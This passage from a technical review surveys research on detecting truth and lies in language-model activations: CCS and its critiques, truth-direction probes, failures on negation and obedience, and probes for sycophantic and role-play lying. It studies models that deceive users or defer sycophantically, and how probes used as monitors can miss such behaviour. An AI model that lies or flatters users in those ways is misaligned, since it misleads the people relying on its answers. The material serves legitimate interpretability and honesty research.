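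Even for UnifiedQA, it isn't clear that the prefix made the model imitate someone who gets things wrong. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledged that the unusual prompt may have confused the model. On film reviews, "positive" and "negative" were normally its two most probable next words. With the prefix, words unrelated to the review became more probable than either, including many numbers, which also appeared in the prefix. Burns and colleagues took this as some evidence of imitation, but it looks at least as much like confusion about what kind of answer to give.

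The layer mattered too. For UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues applied CCS to the encoder, which runs before the model begins to write an answer. When they applied it to the decoder instead, the prefix cut CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the output. The simplest explanation is that the encoder identified the review's sentiment and the decoder then used it poorly, which doesn't require a second head. People would have answered these questions correctly, so the model's wrong outputs weren't predictions of a human mistake. The experiment shows that a probe can be more accurate than the output, but it doesn't test the case that would favour the coexistence claim, in which the model repeats a common error while the probe gives the truth.

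A test on DeBERTa is cleaner evidence for the same point. Burns and colleagues used a version that had only learned to fill in missing words, and they put the answer word in the middle of the text, so there was little reason for the output at the final token to contain the answer. CCS still scored 93.7% on Amazon reviews, against 71.6% for the best reading they could get from the output.

### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

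The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth would pass its consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can pass it perfectly.

A probe for whether a question has an even number of letters can have zero loss, and no probe for truth could have a lower one. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe outputs p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0. The probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is zero, so the loss is zero. For a question with an odd number of letters, the probe outputs 0 and 1, and the loss is again zero. Its averaged answer is "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to every question with an odd number.

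A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing each probability p in a question's pair with 1 − p reverses the probe's answer. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the averaged answer falls from 0.85 to 0.15. Under the original loss, this would change the penalty from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term favours low probabilities for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias, so the flip leaves the loss unchanged. Flipping the answers to the right questions can therefore turn any probe into a probe for any other property without changing the corrected loss.

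One reply is that features in a real network aren't arbitrary. Whether a question has an even number of letters is of little use to a language model, and CCS can only take a weighted sum of what the model has computed. Farquhar and colleagues conceded that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express these solutions, or that training would find them.

That reply is good when there is plenty of data but weaker when there is little. UnifiedQA represents each token with 1,024 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can usually reproduce any yes-or-no pattern on a few hundred texts. Either way, the reply changes the argument for CCS. A low loss no longer counts as evidence that a probe has found truth, so the argument depends on which features a network makes easy to find.

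### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, using film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters.

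All three methods separated positive reviews from negative ones with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance when "Banana" or "Shed" was added. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, but a substantial number of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

This result is odd because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same word, "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that responded only to that word would give both halves the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to combine the word with the answer, giving a high output for "positive" plus "Banana" and for "negative" plus "Shed", and a low output for the other two combinations. Normalisation doesn't remove this combined feature, because it averages out to zero across the "positive" texts and across the "negative"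 ones. Truth has the same form, since it depends on whether the answer matches the review, so a normalisation step that removed every such feature would also remove truth.

Real data is unlikely to have "banana" inserted at random, but it does contain opinions, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her verdict on each review, randomly chosen as positive or negative, and ended with "I think it is" and an answer word. The probes predicted Alice's verdict well and the review's actual sentiment badly.

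This looks like the failure that labels were supposed to cause, even though no labels were used. But the prompt strongly encourages it, because if everyone copies Alice, a good predictor should expect the text to go on to agree with her. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues also pointed out that the probe may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, rather than represent Alice's opinion.

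A third experiment avoids that problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The model had to name the topic of a text after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. She always got those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting point. They did well on other topics, but on a new text about a company, almost half gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, and most of the rest gave the correct one. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

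This experiment comes closest of all the CCS experiments to supporting the coexistence claim. The activations formed four groups that could be split by either the correct topic or Alice's answer, so both readings were available in the same network on the same texts. However, the model had to compute Alice's answer only because the prompt described her habits, so the result doesn't show that a model keeps a separate human answer when no such person is in the prompt. Because CCS had no labels, its starting point determined which reading it returned.

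Someone who knew about the bananas could repair CCS by normalising the banana reviews and the shed reviews separately, which removes the unwanted combination and leaves truth. To do the same for human opinion, a researcher would have to separate the questions that people answer "yes" from those they answer "no". On questions that people get right, this also separates the questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no", so the repair would erase truth along with opinion. It could work only with questions that people get wrong, and the researcher would have to know what people believe about them.

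### Better prompts

Farquhar and colleagues also tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common misconceptions. It is a better test here than film reviews because popular belief and truth often differ on its questions. The unlabelled methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, with or without a fictional professor who follows those instructions. The gain was largest for PCA and k-means.

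Farquhar and colleagues considered this a defect, because a method that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. Burns might disagree, since he expected that researchers might have to prompt a model suitably before it would represent whether a statement is true. Asking for literal answers is a reasonable way to do that. But the experimenters knew which prompt was better only because they had the correct answers. Without them, a prompt that made the model play someone who confidently believes falsehoods might look just as good.

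### What the contrast pairs contribute

CCS's loss contributes less to its accuracy than its name suggests. Burns and colleagues also ran PCA on the differences between the two halves of each pair, with no consistency or confidence term, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report that Scott Emmons drew attention to this in 2023. He estimated that PCA achieved roughly 97–98% of CCS's performance and attributed most of CCS's performance to the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues then found that CCS and PCA agree on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

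There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. Call the scores for the two halves of a pair a and b, both of which average zero after normalisation. PCA looks for the direction in which a − b varies most, and

variance of (a − b) = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab.

The first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when a and b have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. So PCA on pairs already favours most of what the CCS loss favours. The two statements in a pair differ in little except whether the answer is right, which makes truth much easier to detect.

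CCS also depends on the researcher's choice of questions. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that Burns and colleagues trained CCS only on question sets in which each answer was correct equally often, and finds that an imbalance can make the method fail.

Normalisation may explain this. If an activation is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, the difference between the halves of a pair in a balanced set is 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", the "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. Subtracting these averages leaves differences of 0.4 for most questions and −3.6 for the rest. The variance falls to 1.44, so truth stands out much less against other features. If every answer is "yes", the true text always ends in "Yes", so normalisation removes truth completely and the variance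 is zero.

A researcher who can't answer the questions can't check the balance directly. Asking each question in both directions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault and whether it is missing, would guarantee balance. But a person would also have to arrange this for the search to find truth rather than something else.

### Twenty directions or one?

Burns hoped that a search would return a short list of truth-like features. Roger (2023) tested this in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* by running CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too. Choosing which of the 20 to include in a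 combination takes 20 bits, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, rather than the handful Burns expected.

This matters only if the directions classify some statements differently. Suppose every true statement has activations (1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every statement correctly, as does one that uses only the second. The two directions are at right angles, but they classify every statement the same way, so there is no need to choose between them. One of the CCS paper's authors made a similar argument in reply to Roger, saying that two well-separated clusters can be divided by many different planes.

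One of Roger's experiments favours that reading. He removed the activations' component along the line from the average false text to the average true text, and both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. In the two-number example, removing the component along (1, 1) leaves every statement at (0, 0). So the 20 directions may well each capture part of a single feature. But Roger chose datasets on which a supervised probe scored at least 90%, and he didn't compare the directions on questions that people get wrong, so the result fits a feature for human opinion as well as a feature for truth.

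Some of his other findings are harder to answer. Untrained random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, because the scoring method picks the better of the two signs and so no probe scores below 50%. Comparing CCS with a coin toss therefore makes it look better than it is. The CCS author accepted the point but noted that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

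Roger also found that CCS probes often broke the consistency rule on new questions, classing both halves of a pair as true or both as false. A probe that ignores the text and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2, and the CCS probes sometimes did worse. They stayed accurate because they were usually more confident about the half they got right. The CCS author replied that accuracy matters more than the loss, and that an unlabelled method can always include the questions of interest in its training data. That is reasonable when somebody knows the answers, but otherwise researchers can't measure accuracy and have only the loss to judge a probe by.

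Adding "That's right!" to the end of a text also made CCS much less accurate at the last layer of GPT-J, the model in these tests most like later chatbots. A supervised probe at the same layer was unaffected, and CCS was more robust when it used activations from eight layers earlier. Roger suggested that the last layer mainly keeps what the model needs to predict the next word. If so, some of CCS's early failures were due to the choice of layer rather than the absence of a truth-like feature.

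### CCS after 2023

By January 2024, CCS in its original form no longer looked especially promising for eliciting knowledge, according to the review *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*. The reviewer still credited CCS with showing that simple methods that use no labels could work better than many people expected.

Work on newer models has found the same dependence on prominence. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) fitted probes with and without labels at every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, to recover the models' preferences from contrast pairs rather than to find truth. Both kinds of probe did worse in the first half of the network, but the performance of probes fitted without labels also changed abruptly between layers. The paper's explanation is that a supervised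 probe needs the wanted feature only to exist, while an unsupervised probe needs it to be the most salient difference within the pairs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, adds that even CCS requires someone to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, which is easy for questions about cats and mammals but may be hard for questions that people barely understand.

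*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of calculation behind PCA. An eigenproblem can be solved exactly, which would remove the dependence on a random starting point. Every run of the experiment with the unstated opinion would then return the same reading, but that reading could be Alice's opinion. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the CCS loss and proposes measures of how robust a model's latent knowledge is. According to the paper, the probe's output can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of truth. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem applies to that interpretation too, because a probe for any other property could have the same loss.

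Research on eliciting answers without labels now extends beyond probes. In 2026, Anthropic described two proposed ways to get truthful outputs on tasks beyond human ability: unsupervised elicitation, and training on easy tasks in the hope that the model will succeed on hard ones. It warned that most techniques of either kind are likely to face the same set of challenges.

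## Truth directions trained on labelled statements

Unlike an unlabelled search, a labelled probe can work even when truth isn't the most prominent difference between two texts. But it can also learn anything else that coincides with truth on the labelled statements, and much of the work on labelled probes has looked for these coincidences.

### Two ways to fit the direction

The earlier example with Paris and the penguins used the difference of means. The other common method, logistic regression, adjusts the probe's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

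*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses logistic regression. It subtracts the average activations of the training statements, takes a weighted sum z of what remains, and converts z into the probability that the statement is true, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The training penalty is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so confident mistakes influence the weights most. At z = 2, for example, p is 0.88, and the penalty is 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false.

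The two methods can find different directions in the same data. In this invented example, truth changes only the first number, but the statement's length changes both.

| Statement | Activations | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| False, long | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| True, short | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| False, short | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which ranks the short true statement below the long false one. Logistic regression can find (1, −1), which subtracts the effect of length and separates the statements perfectly. But the difference of means describes the effect of truth on the activations. Adding (2, 0) to the activations of the short false statement gives exactly those of the short true one, so this direction is better for experiments that change a model's activations.

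*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a similar pattern that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023. Logistic regression classified statements better than the difference of means on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and about as well on larger ones, while interventions along the difference of means had more effect. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for deception but the reverse for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's stated opinion.

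### The trouble with "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and it was highly accurate. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. This happened even when the training data included some other negated sentences.

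Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and found truth directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. But the direction for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" seemed to differ from the direction for the same kind of sentence with "not". In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions. Activations for true and false statements differ in the same way along a general direction, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Along a polarity-sensitive direction, adding "not" reverses the difference.

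We can picture the polarity-sensitive direction as a signal for whether the city and country in a sentence match. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but only "Paris is in France" names a matching pair. In this invented example, the first number tracks truth and the second tracks whether the pair matches. A researcher fits one probe at each layer, using only the statements without "not".

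| Statement | Early layer | Score along (1, 3) | Middle layer | Score along (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 3) | 10 | (3, 1) | 10 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −3) | −10 | (−3, −1) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −3) | −8 | (3, −1) | 8 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 3) | 8 | (−3, 1) | −8 |

The early-layer probe correctly classifies every statement it was trained on but gets every negated one wrong. The middle-layer probe gets all four right because the signal for truth is stronger than the signal for the match at that layer.

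*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model. Probes fitted to plain statements about cities separate true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes have an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always rank false statements above true ones. Their performance on negated statements recovers in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explains about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explains more than the polarity-sensitive one.

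Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so their two directions may describe an intermediate stage of the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth. A researcher who chose layer 7 because it scored almost perfectly on plain statements would get a reporter that was wrong about almost every sentence with "not".

The failures on negation therefore don't show that the model lacks a general truth direction. If the researcher trains on all four statements in the example, the signal for the match averages out, and the difference of means is (2, 0) in the early layer and (6, 0) in the middle one. Either direction separates the true statements from the false ones. This fix is easy, but the researcher has to think of including negated statements.

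### Truth, probability and obedience

Language models learn to predict text, so a probe might identify statements that the model finds probable rather than true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this and two other possible confusions on Llama 3.3 70B. Bürger co-wrote the paper, and two of the probes they tested use training data from the earlier work by Marks, Tegmark and Bürger.

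The test of probability uses a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After sixteen rounds with mostly wrong answers, the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer to the next question than to the right one. In the test of belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. In the test of obedience, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", above a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]".

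In a further test, Von Klinski and colleagues prompted models to play fifteen characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They placed both the character's answer and the ordinary assistant's correct answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell the two answers apart. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

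| What the probe learned from | Probability | Nora's belief | Obedience | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Statements in a chat, plus answers that defy an instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The probes did well on the test of probability, so they weren't simply measuring how much the model expected an answer. But the quiz prints the correct answer before each reply, so a probe could pass by detecting whether the reply repeats it. A probe for common opinion would pass too, because the quiz changes only what the model expects in that conversation, and people still commonly say that 11 is prime.

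Obedience is the more serious problem. The probe trained on plain statements scores 0.070, which means it ranks a wrong answer in the requested brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets about 93% of the time. Its training statements contained no instructions to obey, so it can't have learned about obedience directly from the labels. The model may represent false statements and disobedient replies in similar ways, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid both. A probe for what a human rater would approve of might well rank the answers the same way.

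To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt requires a wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive. They designed the new probe to pass the tests of probability and obedience, so its perfect scores there aren't surprising. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because it wasn't trained on the characters.

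Von Klinski and colleagues concluded from other probes that there are probably further confusions that nobody has identified. For one of these probes, the model is asked "Did you lie?" after each answer, and the probe reads the activations at its reply. On Gemma 4, a newer model, this probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on role-play.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

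A probe with enough weights can learn a pattern that the model never computed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fits some of its probes to 1,116 statements with 4,096 activations each. With so many more weights than statements, a perfect fit to the training data is very little evidence that the model computed the pattern.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains a probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, any success must come from the probe memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. If a simple probe scores 95% on truth and 60% on the control, its selectivity is 35 points. A larger probe might score 96% and 90%, but its higher accuracy would be less impressive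 because its selectivity is only 6 points.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used related safeguards on 500 medical exam questions. They put the correct and incorrect answers to each question together in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by remembering facts. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels. This check is less demanding than a control task, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that even a probe good at memorising could carry over to new questions.

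Their best evidence against this worry comes from comparing simple and complicated probes. The difference of means, which has no weights to adjust, did as well as logistic regression, and a small neural network did no better than either. If the accuracy came mostly from the probe rather than from the model's representations, the more flexible probes should have been more accurate.

### Whether the model uses the direction

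A probe might read information that never affects the model's output. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by asking a model whether a statement was true or false and changing its activations along the truth direction partway through the computation. This altered the probabilities of "True" and "False", which is evidence that the model used the direction for that task.

However, a direction that affects a true-or-false answer might represent the answer the model is about to give rather than whether the statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* has results that fit this reading. When the prompt asks "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:", the probes point in different directions from those fitted to plain statements. Probes trained on sums with two operations transfer weakly to facts about cities when the statements are plain, but reach an average AUROC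 of 0.96 with the question added. Removing the word "Answer" brings the directions back close to the plain ones. The model may represent its upcoming answer similarly across subjects, which would make the probes look more general without making them better evidence of an honest reporter.

Mishra and colleagues also compared their probe with the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was medically correct. The two did equally well. A probe that does no better than the model's own answer may be useful as a monitor, but it doesn't suggest that the model has a second, better answer.

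### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more broadly. They trained probes on five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as the transitivity of implication
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
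- ethical, meaning behaviour that people generally recognise as right

On Llama 3.3 70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth and transferred well to the other four. A probe for definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical statements.

Transfer between fact and fiction is impressive but not quite what an honest reporter needs. If a direction marks as true the statement that someone carried a ring to Mordor, which never happened, it may be tracking what an informed speaker would accept as correct. Von Klinski and colleagues tested their new probe on role-play, with labels that follow the real world, and it did worst on fictional characters. Its AUROC was 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, against an average of 0.976.

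Probes trained on the five kinds of truth almost completely failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In *sycophantic lying*, the model first answers a science question alone, then changes its answer to match a user who claims to be an expert. Ying and colleagues paired each case with one in which the user gives the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by agreement alone.

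They call these cases lies because the model contradicts its earlier answer. But a Stanford physicist's opinion is also evidence, and a model that defers to it may have changed its estimate of what is true. The model changed its answer less often when it had been confident. Restricting the data to confident answers or to initially correct ones gave nearly the same results, though an expert's opinion can change even a confident answer. Some of the failed transfer may therefore reflect a change in what the model computes as true.

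In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues count true statements after this prompt as lies, because they violate the user's expectations. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth.

The labels explain much of the 0.28 AUROC. The probe learned to give false statements high scores, so if it had found literal truth, its AUROC would be near 0. If it had found only whether a statement meets the user's expectations, its AUROC should be near 1 on ordinary requests for facts, where users expect the truth. The result is closer to what literal truth would produce, and reversing the scores would give 0.72.

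Other failures depend more on how difficult a statement is than on what kind of statement it is. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* includes statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reaches 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version reaches only 0.57. The decline begins at three cities, where the model has to count. Part of the problem may be that the model hasn't worked out the answer. The study doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare the probes with the model's outputs.

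Mishra and colleagues separately measured the effects of changes that other studies often combine. Rewriting their exam questions in other styles, such as clinical notes or casual speech, reduced the probe's AUROC by about 0.10. Testing it on new medical specialties reduced AUROC by 0.03, and testing it on another exam collection reduced AUROC by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in another. Differences in question format didn't explain the larger drop, so the probe had apparently learned something about how its original collection was made.

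### Why one probe can miss a general direction

In the negation example, the early probe missed an available general direction because nothing in its training data favoured that direction over others. Poor transfer therefore doesn't rule out a general direction.

Ying and colleagues found something similar when they trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lies together. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe for that kind. They then removed its direction from the activations and fitted another probe, repeating this until they had five general directions at right angles to one another. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about concealed insider trading. After removing the general directions and others shared by several kinds, they still found directions that worked on one kind and were near chance on the others.

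But a direction that works everywhere needn't be a single feature in the model. Suppose truth in geography changes only the first of three activations, truth in arithmetic only the second, and truth in ethics only the third. A probe trained on geography and arithmetic can use the direction (1, 1, 0) and classify both perfectly, although the model represents truth in each separately. The probe gives every ethics statement the same score. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, partly because changing the model's activations along the general direction made its answers slightly worse.

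A better test would leave one kind of statement out of the training data. Ying and colleagues cite work by Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly across tasks. This is some evidence for a shared feature. Still, Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

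The angle between two probes can also mislead, since directions at right angles may classify every statement the same way, as Roger's 20 directions may have done. Parts of a direction along which the activations hardly vary can change the angle but have little effect on the scores, so Ying and colleagues weighted each part by how much the activations vary there. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the unweighted similarity. The 98% is less remarkable because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and one of those probes classifies these statements almost perfectly. Still, the result means that two truth directions at right angles aren't good evidence of two separate ideas of truth.

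Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, likewise attribute poor transfer to patterns specific to the training data. They had small Llama models play honest characters, such as a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and found the three directions along which the characters' activations varied most. Probes restricted to those three directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. A probe with three weights instead of thousands is less able to fit coincidental patterns in its training data. The method requires the researcher to decide in advance which characters are honest.

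### Base models and chat models

A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Ying and colleagues compared the two to see whether the further training affects how models represent truth.

Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for Llama 70B and 0.59 for Llama 8B. The directions for ordinary truth and sycophantic lying were also less similar in the chat models than in the base models.

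In two pairs of Qwen models, the directions moved apart this way only when the researchers penalised large weights much more strongly, so the result depends partly on how they fitted the probes. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for a reliable lie detector.

A probe fitted to easy facts is easy to build, but if the finding holds up, training on human approval would make it a less useful reporter in the models people actually talk to, in cases where the model defers to a person. The information is still there, however, since probes trained on sycophantic lies separate them from honest answers almost perfectly in the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

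### How far truth directions count as beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein treat their four requirements for a belief as matters of degree. Truth directions do best on *accuracy*, which requires correct readings where the model should know the answer. Probes are close to perfect on simple facts about cities.

*Coherence* requires readings that fit together logically and survive rephrasing. The directions meet this requirement only in part. In the middle layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities also works on statements containing "not" or "and". But probes did worse when Mishra and colleagues rewrote medical questions, and results also depend on how a prompt asks for an answer.

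*Uniformity* requires that one way of reading truth work on every subject. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein saw Marks and Tegmark's results with negation as weak evidence against it. The later work on layers weakens that evidence, and transfer across five kinds of truth supports uniformity. Counting and sycophantic lies are evidence against it, at least for probes not trained on them. Herrmann and Levinstein would allow a more complicated rule, such as reading different sentences at different layers, if researchers knew in advance which rule to apply.

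*Use* has the least evidence. Interventions show that models use truth directions when a prompt asks whether a statement is true. A belief should also affect other things, such as which plan a model recommends. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody has comprehensive tests for this.

### Two honest directions with opposite labels

Suppose a prompt asks Llama 3.3 70B to play a dishonest person, and the reply is "Paris is in Spain". Ying and colleagues would label the reply honest because it is what the user asked for, while von Klinski and colleagues would label it a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Both groups fitted linear probes to this model, and the probes predicted each group's own labels very well.

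So the network holds enough information for at least two conflicting readouts, one about the statement and one about whether the reply suits the request. This supports a modest version of the coexistence claim. Under the flat-earther's prompt, the model would say that the Earth is flat, while the probe from von Klinski and colleagues still ranks the correct answer higher.

In that experiment, Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so on the remaining questions the truth, the assistant's usual answer and a well-informed person's answer are the same. The probe can identify the correct answer even when a character gets it wrong, but it might do so by predicting what an expert would say.

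The transfer results therefore give less support to the idea of a single honest reporter than they first seem to. One weighted sum can cover many subjects, and a few extra labelled examples can stop a probe from confusing truth with a known alternative such as obedience. But researchers discovered the confusions with negation, obedience and sycophancy because they already knew the right answers and could see the probes getting them wrong. On questions that people can't check, a new confusion would produce wrong answers without anyone noticing.

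## Ordinary models that hold a better answer than they give

A model playing a flat-earther gives wrong answers because it was prompted to. Without such a prompt, ordinary models also repeat common misconceptions, agree with mistaken users and fail to produce facts they have stored. When a probe finds the correct answer in these cases, the model may have computed it but output what a person would expect. But the output and the probe can also disagree for reasons unrelated to people's expectations.

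### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA seems like a natural test because popular belief and truth often differ on its questions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used its 817 questions to test LLaMA 7B, an early open model. They attached a true or false answer to each question and fitted linear probes to the outputs of the model's *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Attention heads are unrelated to the intended and instrumental heads.

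Many of the probes were no better than chance, but the best one, in layer 14, correctly classified 83.3% of the answers held back for testing. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and that of the answers the model wrote.

That gap is between scores on two different tasks. The probe only has to classify answers that someone else has written, while the model has to write its own. The questions have 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones on average, so a probe that labeled every answer false would score about 56%. The model has no equivalent way to get a score like that by default. The random split may also have put answers to the same question in both the training and the test data, which would make classification easier.

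But this is better evidence than a probe fitted to capital cities, because the labels give the truth on questions that many people get wrong, so a probe for popular belief would do badly. The probe may still have learned something other than truth. For example, recognising a cautious tone might help it, since the reference answer to at least one question is "I have no comment".

### What steering changed

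Li and colleagues then tried to use these directions to steer the model's output. They chose the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes and, in each head, found the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. While the model wrote, they shifted each head's activations by a fixed amount along that direction at every token. The shift was the standard deviation of the activations along the direction multiplied by a chosen strength, so a standard deviation of 0.2 and a strength of 15 would give a shift of 3.

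They also steered Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The table gives percentages before and after steering.

| Model | True answers | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

A model could score perfectly on truth by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the middle score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Dividing the middle score by the share of true answers suggests that about 93% of Vicuna's answers were informative before steering and 84% after. For Alpaca the figures are 99% and 98%, so very little of its improvement came from evasive answers.

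Steering applies the same shift to every question, so the shift can't contain the answer to any of them. The content of a steered model's correct answer must come from the model itself. A random direction raised LLaMA's combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, and a CCS direction raised it only to 33.4%.

But the multiple-choice scores rose by only 3 to 6 points. These scores measure whether the model assigns the highest probability to a true answer, without it writing anything. If steering had connected the output to an internal judgement of each answer, they should have improved much more. Steering may instead have made the models write more like a careful person, which helps when they compose their own answers.

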